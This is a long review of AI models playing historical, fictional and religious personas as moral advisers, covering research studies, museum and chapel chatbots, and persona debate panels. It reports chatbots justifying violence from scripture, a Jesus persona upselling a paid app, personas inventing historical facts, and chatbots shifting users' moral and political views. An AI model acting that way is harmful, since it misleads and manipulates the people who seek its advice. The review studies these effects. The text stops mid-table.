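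Yi and colleagues blame models' poor portrayal of villains on safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. They point out that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after safety training, and the two lowest-ranked models were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max. Their figures for single traits only partly fit the explanation. The average penalty was 3.42 for manipulative egoists but 3.43 for loyal paragons, and no safety training discourages loyalty. Schemers may simply be harder to write, because they say one thing while wanting another.

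The scoring is also open to question. Three extra turns of dialogue are worth 0.45 points, slightly more than the drop in score for egoists, so differences in dialogue length could substantially affect the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into the four levels and was also one of the models tested. It had the highest score for playing paragons. A model that writes manipulation badly may also be bad at recognising it in scenes written by other models.

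If the result holds, characters played by such models will tend to be well-meaning. Suppose the hospital's ethics committee adds a persona of the drug company's sales director to hear the self-interested case. The persona will probably either admit things that a real sales director would keep quiet or become openly aggressive, as Maeve did. In both cases the committee gets less practice at spotting misleading arguments than it thinks. This is consistent with the earlier findings that personas make models comply with harmful requests and that models playing bad teachers insult their pupils. Those experiments counted harmful replies, which a model can produce even if it plays a careful liar badly.

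### Nine characters trained from Wikipedia

Training can also give a model a character. In 2023, *Character-LLM* trained a separate copy of a small model for each of nine characters, including Socrates, Martin Luther King, Beethoven and Lord Voldemort. Starting from each character's Wikipedia page, GPT-3.5 listed scenes that had probably happened in the character's life, then wrote them out with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. The Socrates model was trained on about 1,600 of these scenes, or some 896,000 words, so it mostly learned GPT-3.5's version of Socrates.

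The researchers also wrote fewer than a hundred "protective" scenes per character, in which somebody keeps asking about things the character could not know. Without these scenes, the Beethoven model explained how to sort a list in the programming language Python, but with them it said it didn't understand the question.

GPT-3.5 then interviewed the characters and graded them on personality, values, memory, avoiding knowledge they should not have, and stability over a long conversation. The trained characters did better than prompted models of the same size on everything except values, which matter more than manner or memory to someone who wants moral advice from Socrates. The researchers suspect that the trained characters' answers were too short to show their values as fully.

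There is also some reason to doubt the grades for memory. When asked about his parents, the trained Beethoven described a harsh father who beat him, which fits the record, and the paper praises the answer as closer to a real person's. But he also said his mother worked as a seamstress in Vienna during his early years there. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. The invented detail makes the portrayal more vivid, and probably more convincing to a reader who doesn't know the biography.

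### Exaggerated portrayals

In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025) looked for caricature, where a few features crowd out the rest, in GPT-4o's accounts of recent history. They had the model describe each of 197 events from 2000 to early 2025 twice, once as somebody directly affected and once as somebody further away. For the 2022 US Supreme Court ruling that ended federal protection of abortion, the personas were a woman seeking an abortion and an anti-abortion campaigner. None of the personas in the study was a named historical figure.

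To measure exaggeration, the researchers collected the words GPT-4o used when given only the persona and when given only the event, then scored each answer by where it fell between the two. A higher score means the answer is more about being that sort of person and less about what happened. Answers for personas of people directly affected by the event averaged 0.458, and the others averaged 0.384, a moderate difference.

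The method compares the model's answers only with its own other answers. Real disaster survivors also talk about themselves more than analysts do, so part of the gap may be accurate. Measuring how much would require comparing the model's accounts with real testimony. The result is a reason to watch for caricature when models play historical figures, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

In *Artificially Intelligent Political Agents*, a thesis from the Technical University of Vienna, Buchner (2024) had GPT-4 play Winston Churchill, Karl Marx and Niccolò Machiavelli in debates about present-day politics. A program retrieved passages from the men's writings for the model to use. Five readers familiar with the three politicians judged the transcripts, and most found the style very accurate. But in the debate on climate change, Marx addressed his "comrades" in almost every sentence, and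 several readers complained about it.

The readers preferred the debate about economic recession. They thought this was because all three men had faced economic trouble, so the model had real arguments to work from. The model apparently had to make up more when a question was further from the historical record.

Buchner also gave each persona a personality questionnaire. All three scored as less agreeable, less conscientious and more prone to negative feelings than GPT-4 without a persona, and Machiavelli was by far the least agreeable. Buchner points out that nobody has questionnaire results from the real men, so the scores show that the prompt changed the model's answers but not whether it portrayed the men accurately.

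The readers' praise has a similar weakness. One reader enjoyed a speech in which Machiavelli proposes a "state-sponsored venture fund" to protect small businesses, and said that it "really resembles my view of Machiavelli". This reader was comparing the speech with their own idea of Machiavelli. Comparing it with the historical record would mean accounting for a passage in his *Discourses on Livy* where he says that a well-ordered republic keeps its treasury rich and its citizens poor. The fund may be consistent with that passage, but the readers were not asked to check this in the survey.

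### Experts and the Dennett model

A model's imitation of a philosopher is best tested while the philosopher is alive to answer the same questions. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind who was then alive. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model to each question without picking the best. For each question, they then showed people Dennett's answer alongside the model's four and asked which was Dennett's.

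*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* tested whether people could pick out Dennett's own answers to ten questions from among a language model's. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers expected 25 experts on Dennett's work to score 80%, but they scored 51%. If the experts either recognised his answer or guessed blindly, they recognised it in only about 39% of cases. Readers of philosophy blogs did nearly as well, at 48%, and ordinary participants were close to chance. On two of the questions, at least one machine answer got more of the experts' votes than Dennett's own. Machine answers about robots and free will were among those that misled the experts.

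This result is impressive for a model from 2020 that is now far behind the best. But the experts were choosing between short passages, and a passage can sound like Dennett while getting his position slightly wrong. Dennett had also written about robots and free will for decades, so the model had plenty of material to recombine. The experiment included no questions on topics he had never discussed, where people would most want a Dennett persona. Each question also had four machine answers, which gave the model four chances to produce one that looked better than Dennett's own.

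Nobody can run this test on Socrates. The Dennett result suggests that a panel of scholars could not replace it, because even people who knew Dennett's work well failed to tell him from imitations half the time.

### What "what would Socrates decide?" can mean

Someone who asks what Socrates would decide may mean the man who died in Athens in 399 BC, but no evidence can settle what he would have done, especially about a road tunnel. They may mean the character in Plato's dialogues, in which case there is at least a text to check. Or they may want to know what the principles Plato's Socrates defends imply for a modern case. That question is about an argument, so a good answer doesn't have to sound like Socrates.

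Plato's texts conflict, which complicates the second version, even though it looks the easiest. In the *Apology*, Socrates is on trial for his life. He tells the jury that if they release him on condition that he give up philosophy, he will obey the god rather than them and carry on. He also recalls that when a group of tyrants ruling Athens ordered him and four others to fetch a man for execution, he went home instead.

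In the *Crito*, Socrates is in prison waiting to be executed, and his friend Crito offers to help him escape. Socrates decides to stay after imagining how the Laws of Athens would argue against it. They would say that a citizen must either persuade the city that it is wrong or do what it commands, and that Socrates accepted this by living there all his life.

Two Socrates personas can both quote Plato correctly and still give different advice. Suppose a superior orders the inspector who found the crack in the tunnel to keep quiet about it. A persona that draws on the *Apology* will tell him to report the crack anyway. One that draws only on the *Crito* may tell him that he accepted the rules when he took the job, so he should argue with his superior and, if that fails, obey.

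Scholars have proposed several ways of reconciling the two dialogues. One common reading is that Socrates refuses to do wrong but accepts wrong done to him, which implies that the inspector should report the crack and accept his dismissal without a fight. Others think that the speech of the Laws is meant to persuade Crito and doesn't express Socrates' own full view, in which case the inspector can learn very little from it. A persona that gives one confident answer is relying on one disputed reading, probably without mentioning that scholars disagree.

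A model that plays Socrates faithfully might not give an answer. Several of Plato's dialogues end with the speakers more confused than when they started, and in the *Apology* Socrates says that a divine sign kept him out of politics. On an ethics committee, he might well question the other members and then abstain, so a prompt that requires him to vote changes the character.

### A captain whose writers protect him

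Fictional characters have a complete record, but it may not be consistent. Jean-Luc Picard, the captain in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, must follow the Prime Directive, which forbids interference with less advanced societies. In "Pen Pals" (1989), a planet is about to break apart. Picard first decides to let its people die, then hears a frightened child asking for help over the radio and has his crew save the planet. In "Homeward" (1994), another planet is losing its atmosphere, and he refuses to rescue anyone. A few villagers survive only because a crew member's brother smuggles them aboard.

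Picard may decide differently in the two episodes because he can't ignore a child's direct plea. But different people wrote them, five years apart, and each had to build an hour of television around the decision. A model that plays Picard and has to decide about the tunnel can find a precedent for following the safety rule and another for breaking it when somebody is in danger. The frightened child could correspond to either the ambulance crews who need the tunnel or the drivers underneath the crack.

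Picard's decisions also turn out well because his writers choose the outcomes. In "Pen Pals", the repair works and the ship's doctor erases the child's memory of the visit, so breaking the rule does almost no harm. If a script had him keep one lane of the tunnel open under watch, the roof would hold unless the writers wanted it to fall. A real engineer who has made such decisions for twenty years has a record that includes her mistakes. Picard's successes are evidence of what his writers admired, and a model trained on these stories may have learned that bold exceptions tend to work.

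An official might still find it helpful to hear the case for an exception from a character who takes both the rule and the people seriously. But the official has to judge that case by its reasons, without giving it extra credit for the captain's record.

### Record, interpretation and training

A persona's advice may come from the character's record, from later interpretations of it, or from values the model acquired in training. A user sees only the advice, so the three sources are easy to confuse.

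Models are not very reliable even about plain historical facts. In 2025, visitors to an exhibition in Vienna played a text game in which they travelled back to July 1936 to investigate the murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick by a former student. A language model ran the game, with instructions to stick to historical facts. Glasauer, Jahrmann and Brandstetter (2026), in *Analysing Historical Distortion in Large Language Model Roleplay*, checked the people who appeared in 79 of these games. Of 24 historical figures who appeared in person under their full names, only eight could have been in Vienna at the time. The game tested the models as narrators, not as advisers, but models that misplace historical figures may also misstate a philosopher's opinions.

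Later interpretation is harder to catch because it often sounds more like the character than the historical record does. Many people associate Machiavelli with the sentence "the end justifies the means", but it doesn't appear in *The Prince*. A model's training data contains far more text about Machiavelli than by him, so a Machiavelli persona may well say it. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, Martin Luther King names Socrates as someone who practised civil disobedience. That description fits the Socrates of Plato's *Apology* but may not fit the Socrates of the *Crito*. A Socrates persona that recommends civil disobedience could be drawing on Plato, King or one of the many people who have quoted King.

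Historians also have to interpret, so interpretation is not in itself a defect. The killer in the Vienna case was diagnosed with schizophrenia in 1931, and a historian would ask whether a modern doctor would agree. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025), an earlier paper on the same game, objects that the models offered their own interpretations of such facts without any caveat. A historian who does the same can at least say afterwards what the interpretation was based on.

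Values from training are easiest to see when characters agree on things they should disagree about. In Buchner's debates, the three politicians mostly agreed on what the problems were and differed over how to solve them. Machiavelli died in 1527 and could not have had a view on climate change, so his persona's acceptance that it is a serious problem probably comes from GPT-4, which would have said the same without the persona. The models' difficulty playing egoists in Moral RolePlay may have the same cause.

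Comparing the persona's answer with the default assistant's, as with the captain's rule about damaged structures, helps identify which values come from training. A recommendation that changes with the persona could still come from either the record or later interpretation. To tell which, someone has to ask the persona which passage it relies on and then look the passage up.

### The case for moral exemplars

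One argument for reasoning from characters comes from virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express and holds that people learn what to do partly by thinking about admirable individuals. xlr8harder's essay *What Would Claude Do?* argues that a well-understood character can guide people in situations that no rule covers. It starts from an invented picture of Jesus posting a tactless reply on Facebook. The Bible doesn't mention social media, yet people from very different backgrounds agree at once that Jesus would not have posted it.

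According to xlr8harder, a character needs two qualities for a model to play it faithfully. One is resilience, meaning that the character's motives and actions fit together well enough to survive reinterpretation. When George Lucas re-edited *Star Wars* so that a bounty hunter shoots at Han Solo first, fans rejected the change because it didn't fit who Solo was. The other is density, meaning that the record shows the character in many kinds of situations and in enough detail. John Wick, the hitman in a series of action films, has little density. It's easy to predict what he would do to a person who hurt his dog, but not how he would behave at a child's birthday party.

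The essay uses these ideas to criticise the default assistant. It describes that character as a patchwork of rules and company caution with no deeper reason for being helpful or honest, so nobody can say what it would do when no rule applies. The essay argues that developers should build a better character through training. It does not propose that users prompt a model to play Jesus or Han Solo, though the makers of some chatbots in effect do this with religious figures. The two qualities are also useful for choosing a persona. The Christmas traditionalist from the moral questionnaires, for example, had almost no density.

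The argument has limits. The Facebook example works because it asks what Jesus would not do, and agreement on that still leaves many options open. Christians who know the same Gospels well have disagreed for centuries about war, wealth and punishment. Agreement among fans is also weak evidence that a character has good judgement, since fans could all agree on what a foolish character would do. Density can also reduce resilience. Picard appears in seven seasons of *The Next Generation*, four films and a later series, and the more situations his writers put him in, the more chances they have to contradict one another. Socrates has the same problem even within Plato's writings, and Xenophon portrays him rather differently.

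A small experiment in Han (2023), *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, seems to show a model learning from an exemplar. Han gave ChatGPT a standard dilemma in which Mrs Jones recognises a former neighbour, Mr Thompson, who escaped from prison and has since lived an honest life. ChatGPT said that she should report him and cited the law, accountability and fairness. Han then had it read King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and list the moral lessons, which included the duty to fight injustice. When Han asked about the prisoner again and told it to consider these lessons, ChatGPT said that Mrs Jones should not report him, citing rehabilitation, the benefit to the community, and the need to balance justice with mercy.

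ChatGPT changed both its decision and its reasons. The letter never mentions escaped prisoners, so Han takes the change as evidence that ChatGPT can apply a moral lesson from one case to another. But this was one short conversation, and Han told the model to use the letter in the second question, which may have hinted that a different answer was welcome. Han did not try the same request with a text that favours strict obedience, or ask the question again.

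King's letter also probably doesn't support the new answer. King writes that someone who breaks an unjust law should do it openly and be willing to accept the penalty. Thompson fled his penalty and hid under a new name, and nothing in the dilemma suggests that the law he broke was unjust. Perhaps ChatGPT took a general mood of mercy and resistance from the letter and missed the condition that matters most here. A careful reader of King could defend the first answer, "report", so the change to "do not report" may not be moral learning.

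### Naming a figure or supplying the texts

Han's experiment used no persona. ChatGPT read King's words but did not have to speak as King. A prompt such as "Answer as Martin Luther King" assigns the persona but supplies none of his words, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. That probably includes more of the "I have a dream" speech and school essays about him than of the letter's argument about penalties.

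Supplying the text lets the user check the model's answer against it, but does not guarantee a faithful imitation. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) compared ways of getting a model to write like people of an earlier period. Putting passages from the period in the prompt worked poorly, though the researchers did not try every variation. Further training on about 200 such passages, at a cost of $29.50, produced text close to the originals in style.

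Imitating a historical figure's style is easier than keeping modern ideas out of the answers, because a model given extra training still has everything it learned before. The researchers therefore also considered GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. They describe training only on period texts as the one method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. But GPT-1914 is in the same class as GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it can't reason or converse like a current assistant. Training a model this way for Socrates is probably impossible, because so little Greek from his lifetime survives.

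*If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) describes a museum project in which a designer named Engstrøm wanted visitors to talk with a mannequin but worried that the chatbot would make up historical facts. She gave it *Pelle the Conqueror*, a Danish novel about workers' struggles, instead of restricting it to dry source material, and had it answer as the main character. Visitors know that Pelle is fictional, so an invented detail does less harm. The paper notes that it would still be unfortunate if a poor man in 19th-century Denmark named sushi as his favourite dish. The approach suits a museum because nobody there acts on what Pelle says, but an official who has to decide about a tunnel needs accurate facts.

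With Socrates, the choice of texts may decide what the model recommends. The official could test this by giving the model the inspector's dilemma several times in each of four versions: with no persona, as Socrates by name only, as Socrates with the *Apology* in the prompt, and as Socrates with the *Crito*. If all four versions recommend reporting the crack, the model's own values are enough to explain the advice. If the name-only answer matches the answer with one of the dialogues, that hints at which Socrates the model plays by default. If the two dialogues lead to opposite recommendations, the official has to work out herself which argument applies to the inspector.

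## Persona advisers in use and their effect on people

Few people who consult a persona run a comparison like that one. Most ask a question, often about something that worries them, and get a single answer. Chatbots that speak as religious figures have answered such questions from the public since about 2023. Most accounts of these chatbots come from journalists or the makers, who rarely follow users long enough to learn what they did with the advice.

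### A Jesus in the confessional

In August 2024, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, put an avatar of Jesus on a screen inside a confessional. HSLU, the university that helped build it, wanted to know how far people would confide in a machine and accept its answers. According to ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine*, Whisper turned the visitor's speech into text, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply as Jesus, and a commercial avatar service spoke it. Philipp Haslbauer, who put the system together, added no specific safeguards because GPT-4o had handled controversial topics fairly well. The character's good behaviour therefore depended largely on OpenAI's post-training.

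Visitors held about 900 conversations with the avatar in two months, on subjects such as love, loneliness, war and sexual abuse in the Church. Marco Schmid, the chapel's theologian, noticed that they took the conversations seriously. According to stol.it's *Mit dem KI-Jesus im Beichtstuhl*, 60% of the 290 people who filled in a questionnaire afterwards felt religiously or spiritually stimulated. But these people had chosen to enter the confessional, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the advice they got.

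Some commenters online called the project "blasphemous". Schmid himself complained that the avatar answered quickly and without pauses. But sceptical theologians told him that they might have been better pastors if they had spoken with as much balance and empathy. When a Swissinfo reporter told the avatar that he had to write an article about it, the avatar replied as any chat assistant might have. It praised him for thinking about the role of faith in the modern world and suggested that he consider how technology might strengthen or challenge faith.

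The makers had always planned to run the avatar for a limited time. They switched it off on 20 October after a last public conversation about death, according to HSLU's *Deus in machina*. Parishes and schoolteachers asked for it, but Schmid wanted deeper thought before any decision to bring it back.

### Paid successors

Just Like Me, a California company that sells conversations with digital celebrities, added a Jesus avatar in December 2025. According to AP's *From ‘BuddhaBot’ to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* (2026), a video call costs $1.99 a minute and the avatar remembers earlier calls. The company says it trained the model on the King James Bible and on sermons, but it has not identified the preachers, so callers can't tell whose interpretation they are hearing. Its chief executive, Chris Breed, said users feel "a little accountable to the AI" and become attached to it. People who feel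 accountable to an adviser will probably find it harder to disagree with its advice.

Critics called the product blasphemy, and some thought the real Jesus would have condemned it. The founder, Jeff Tinsley, replied in ChurchLeaders' *What If People Treat ‘Jesus AI’ Like the Real Jesus?* that it reflects Jesus' teachings and is "not Jesus himself", but the company's website invites people to "Talk to Jesus". *New app allows users who pay a fee to chat*, from the conservative Catholic outlet LifeSiteNews, objects to the company's promise of "encouragement — not doctrine". That promise changes the character, since the Jesus of the Gospels teaches a good deal of doctrine, some of it harsh.

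Newer makers use similar disclaimers. Rabey (2026), in *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom*, quotes the makers of Jesus Interactive calling their avatar a "devotional interface" that "isn't a theological claim". On their home page, they promise "Heaven at your fingertips". Even if a disclaimer corrects what users believe about the avatar, they still hear its advice in the voice of Jesus.

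When asked about AI and religion, the Lucerne avatar and the one from Just Like Me both replied that AI can be a tool for exploring or understanding Scripture. Like the Machiavelli persona's view of climate change, this answer probably came from the models' training or the makers' instructions. Something similar seems to have happened with Historical Figures, an iPhone app from early 2023 that simulated thousands of dead people. Its version of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the Nazi SS, expressed regret for the Holocaust, and critics complained that the app made such men look better than they were.

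A company can also use a persona to sell its product. Graham Martin, an atheist who hosts a podcast, tried an app called Text With Jesus and thought its answers were very good. Then the Jesus character encouraged him to upgrade to the premium version. A believer might find that harder to ignore than an ordinary advertisement.

### Chatbots built on scripture

Matthew Sanders, whose company makes a Catholic chatbot, warns against "AI wrappers", which put a religious interface on a general model not trained on religious texts. He sells a rival product, but his description fits the Lucerne avatar fairly well. He recommends grounding the chatbot in religious texts, but the chatbots based on the Bhagavad Gita show that this approach also has problems.

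In the Gita, a Hindu scripture, the god Krishna advises the warrior Arjuna about duty before a battle. Tabla's *Many Are Turning to Faith-based Chatbots for Spiritual Guidance* describes Vijay Meel, a 25-year-old in Rajasthan who told a chatbot called GitaGPT that he was lost after failing his banking exams again. The chatbot answered as Krishna and told him to focus on his actions and stop worrying about their fruit. The advice is close to a famous verse and is sensible for someone who has failed an exam.

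Chatbots based on the same scripture also gave alarming answers. According to Atheist Republic's *Hindu AI Chatbots Justify Violence Using Religious Texts*, GitaGPT cited a line from the Gita and said that killing someone to protect dharma, or religious and moral duty, is justifiable. Atheist Republic campaigns against religion, but The Quint, an Indian news site, also found Gita chatbots that condoned violence. One said that disbelievers are "doomed to destruction". Its maker, Vineet, blamed the text's setting, a battlefield where cousins fight each other.

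In the Bhagavad Gita, Krishna does tell Arjuna to fight, but many readers, including Gandhi, have understood the battle as a struggle within a person. A chatbot that quotes the verse to someone who asks whether he may kill leaves out the setting and this tradition of interpretation. Following the text's wording more closely would not have made the answer safer.

Scientific American reports that Khan, the developer of QuranGPT, received threats along with praise and felt pressure to take it offline, but kept it running. He hopes it will help people who won't spend the time to study their religion. Other developers have shut down or overhauled their models because of misinformation or worries about privacy, the anthropologist Beth Singler told AP.

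Seiji Kumagai, a Buddhist theologian at Kyoto University, has been more cautious. His team trained BuddhaBot only on early Buddhist scriptures. A later version, BuddhaBot Plus, adds ChatGPT, which presumably makes it better at conversation but also brings in whatever else ChatGPT has learned. In February 2026, the university and two companies presented Buddharoid, a humanoid robot monk meant to assist clergy. None of these is open to the public, though Kumagai's team gives access on request and a group in Bhutan has access. Another company, beingAI, has spent years developing an AI Buddhist priest called Emi Jido and has not released it, partly because of ethical questions.

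Some religious personas aren't based on any existing figure. Anis (2026), in *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening*, reports on AI-generated teachers with very large audiences. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, told her that AI may help with information and insight but can't transmit spirituality.

### Councils of thinkers

Two project designs from 2026 let users consult several characters at once, but neither comes with evidence that its users make better decisions.

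The first is a student project at Pratt Institute, a New York design school, described in *The Council*. A user writes down a dilemma and either talks to one philosopher or watches up to five debate it. The students had interviewed people who use AI for advice. Some liked its neutrality, while others found it generic because it has no experience of life. The students chose philosophers because a distinct historical voice might hold people's interest and still seem unreal enough to argue with.

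Sun, Ye and colleagues, students who made an app in which five philosophers debate, say that most AI tools aim to bring users back, whereas theirs should leave them with something to think about. However, the app also has a feature that brings people back, a daily quote for their phone chosen using the quotations they save. The students conclude that the app helps people think critically and independently, but they describe no test of this. One person they interviewed wanted help committing to an option, which the debate might make harder.

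The other project is open-source software, described in Gitpedia's *Council of high intelligence* (2026). It has 18 personas, including Aristotle, Machiavelli and a few living people, such as the programmer Linus Torvalds. Each persona first restates the problem, in case the user has asked the wrong question. Each then analyses it separately, challenges at least two others, and states a final position in 100 words. The report to the user starts with the unresolved questions.

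To discourage easy agreement, two members have to make the best case for the opposite view if more than 70% of the members agree too early. A two-thirds majority breaks ties, with extra weight for members whose expertise fits the question. Another rule keeps the Socrates persona from asking questions indefinitely.

These rules have odd effects on small councils. The suggested ethics council has three members, Marcus Aurelius, Socrates and Lao Tzu. Two out of three is only 67%, which is below the dissent rule's threshold, so the rule applies only when all three agree. Two of them must then argue against their own view. The user would see disagreement even on a question with an obvious answer, because the software requires it.

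The project's description says that a single model gives one line of reasoning "dressed up as confidence". The project therefore spreads its members across models from different companies and warns against "costume changes on one model". But it only uses models the user has set up, so someone who has only Claude gets all the philosophers from Claude.

### Moral advice that lasts

People who seek out a Krishna chatbot may already agree with it, so news reports can't show whether a persona changes its users' moral views. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people to an adviser at random. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. One argued from deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being. Neither played a named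 philosopher, so they resemble the theory personas described earlier.

The researchers used 20 dilemmas about harmful actions. In ten of them, called incongruent, the harm brings a large benefit, so the two theories disagree. In the ten congruent ones, the benefit is too small and both theories reject the harm. A method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013 turns the answers into two scores:

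$$U = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{congruent}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent}), \qquad D = \frac{P(\text{reject} \mid \text{incongruent})}{1-U}$$

The utilitarian score, $U$, is how much less often a person rejects the harm when the benefit outweighs it. The deontological score, $D$, is how often they reject it when the benefit doesn't decide their answer. For example, someone who rejects the harm in nine of the congruent dilemmas and six of the incongruent ones has a $U$ of 0.3 and a $D$ of about 0.86. The formula for $D$ divides by zero when $U$ is 1, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five participants.

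In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with one of the two chatbots and judged it again. Immediately afterwards, the group with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on $D$ than the other group, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on $U$. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.90 means a random person from the higher group outscores one from the lower group about 74% of the time.

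Two weeks later, everyone judged the dilemmas alone again. The gaps had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, which are still large after one session. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. However, the participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered what they decided with the chatbot. New dilemmas in the last round would have distinguished between the two explanations.

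The second study tested whether the effect extends to political views, using 274 American participants, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7. The chatbots had not been told to discuss politics. People who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on $D$, which in turn made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, by an estimated drop of between about 0.2 and 0.5 points. The utilitarian chatbot raised $U$, but that increase had no clear effect on the policy ratings.

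The 11 policies include both left-wing and right-wing proposals, such as freedom of choice on abortion, a ban on most private gun ownership, and torture in the interrogation of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues think that people with stronger deontological leanings avoid actively endorsing a change that might violate a moral value. That would explain why proposals from both sides lost support.

These drops are indirect effects, which are a statistical model's estimates of how much of the change passes through $D$. The group's overall support may not have fallen by the same amount, because the deontological chatbot also lowered $U$, which could have affected the ratings too. The experiment assigned people to chatbots, not to moral scores, so something else that changes along with $D$ could be responsible for the drops.

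### Does the role make the adviser more persuasive?

These studies had no group that talked to GPT-4o without a moral theory, so they can't show how much an ordinary assistant would have influenced people. An older experiment did include a model without a role, though it was about politics. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote short messages about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged. In some conditions, it took on the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican. The 4,955 participants each read messages from one source, except for a control group that read none.

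Role-play did not clearly make GPT-4's messages more persuasive. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were 1.23 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale than ordinary GPT-4 messages when they argued for a position, and 1.28 points less persuasive when they argued against it. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4 messages were more persuasive than those by professional political consultants, by 3.01 and 2.35 points. But all the consultants were Democrats, and the model's advantage was mainly on right-leaning messages.

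The personas may have been too subtle to make a difference. The prompt banned open references to party, and readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time. The prompt also set the conclusion, which the model had to defend even if a real Democrat or Republican would not, so the personas could change only the wording and the choice of arguments. GPT-4 was a leading model when the researchers collected the data in late 2023, but it's now well out of date.

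A named moral authority might affect people differently, because they can see that they are talking to Jesus or Socrates and may trust him before he says anything. The experiment doesn't test that, but it does show that an adviser can persuade people without playing a role, so a user convinced by a Socrates persona can't assume that the persona was the reason.

### Three personas in an ethics class

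*Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three GPT-4o personas joined students in group discussions. The 45 science and engineering students were in groups of three, and each group discussed a contact lens that records what its wearer sees. Hoon Park spoke for deontology, Mu-Young Lim for practicality, and Yeon-Su Song for care ethics, which stresses looking after people who might be left out. A fourth program ran the discussion. The researchers made the personas undergraduates so that the students would treat them as peers and question them.

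After about an hour, the students rated themselves much higher on noticing ethical issues (by 1.43 standard deviations) and thinking through consequences (by 1.28). But there was no control group, and one of the questions asked whether they were aware that product design can disadvantage certain groups. Students who have just spent an hour on that subject will probably say yes, whether or not a Kantian persona advised them.

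In interviews, some students said the personas raised social concerns that a group of engineers would have missed. One found himself wondering, as he looked for solutions, whether the persona Yeon-Su Song would be satisfied with them, so she had apparently affected his reasoning even when she wasn't speaking.

The students still rated their human classmates higher than every persona for contribution, diversity of views and influence. They complained that the personas agreed with almost everything. The personas objected only to remarks that were plainly wrong or denied a value outright, such as a claim that engineers needn't care about ethics. Students also wanted the personas to explain the reasoning behind their ideas, but the personas rarely did so.

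The students also judged a persona's mistakes differently from a person's. When the care persona suggested putting an LED in a contact lens, one student trusted it less. He said he would have forgiven a human social-welfare student for the same idea, since that person isn't an engineer. So the students expected the persona to know everything because it was an AI, and also to have the personal insight of its character.

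The students also put 59 of their 74 questions (79.7%) to the personas rather than to one another, when an even spread would have been 60%. Several said that questioning a person might seem confrontational, whereas a persona has no feelings to hurt. One student said that when a persona and a classmate had expressed the same opinion, he asked the persona about it and got only about 80% of the answer he wanted.

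### When a committee member consults a persona

If a member of the hospital's ethics committee is unsure about the drug trial and spends an evening discussing it with a Kantian persona, she may arrive at the meeting with a firmer view, even when the persona is a poor likeness of Kant. Lyu and colleagues found that their chatbots influenced people. The team had checked that the chatbots argued from rules or from outcomes, but not that they argued as Kant or a famous utilitarian would have.

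The evening could also affect her votes on other cases. The conversations in the second study were about invented dilemmas, but they seem to have made people more reluctant to support new policies. If the same happened to her, she might be warier of the committee's next proposal without connecting this to the persona. An overly agreeable persona could instead make her more confident in a view that nobody had challenged.

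She can guard against some of this by writing down her view and her reasons before she opens the app. If her view has changed by the end of the evening, she can look for the argument that changed it and put it to her colleagues without mentioning Kant. They can then judge whether it is a good argument. She can also ask them the questions that would have been easier to ask the persona.

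## Panels of personas: the ventilator debates and other group experiments

The committee could also have several personas debate the drug trial and vote on it. In such a persona panel, one member's argument can change another's position, and a majority can outvote a member who is wrong. The benefit depends on how much the members' reasoning differs when the same model produces all of them.

### Six personas and 32 ventilators

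Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, describes ADEPT, a system in which six personas debate a medical dilemma and then vote. In his test case, three English hospital trusts expect 58 adults to need ventilators within 72 hours but have only 32 ventilators. The panel must recommend one of four rules for allocating them.

| Rule | Who gets a ventilator | Can staff take it away for another patient? |
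|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | The patients most likely to survive in the short term | Yes, if a patient's score has become much worse at one of the checks every 48 hours |
| 2. Tie-break lottery | The same ranking, with a lottery if patients tie for the last ventilator; front-line health staff and people from the most deprived areas get an extra ticket | Not stated |
| 3. One-shot allocation | The same ranking | No, treatment continues until the patient dies or it becomes futile |
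| 4. Essential workers | The same ranking, with an extra point for health staff and other essential workers | Yes, as under rule 1 |

Some personas represent an ethical theory and others a stakeholder, such as an intensive care nurse. Each has a file that sets out its main principle, typical questions, decision criteria and "forbidden moves". For example, the Kantian deontologist may not justify harm by its overall benefit, and the consequentialist may not appeal to rights unless it can justify them by their consequences. All the personas run on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at a temperature of 0.7. They make opening statements, reply to one another and then vote by secret ballot. ADEPT saves every prompt and reply so that others can check them.

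Zohny ran two debates with the same scenario and rules. Four personas took part in both, and he replaced the other two for the second.

| Persona | Vote in the first debate | Vote in the second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
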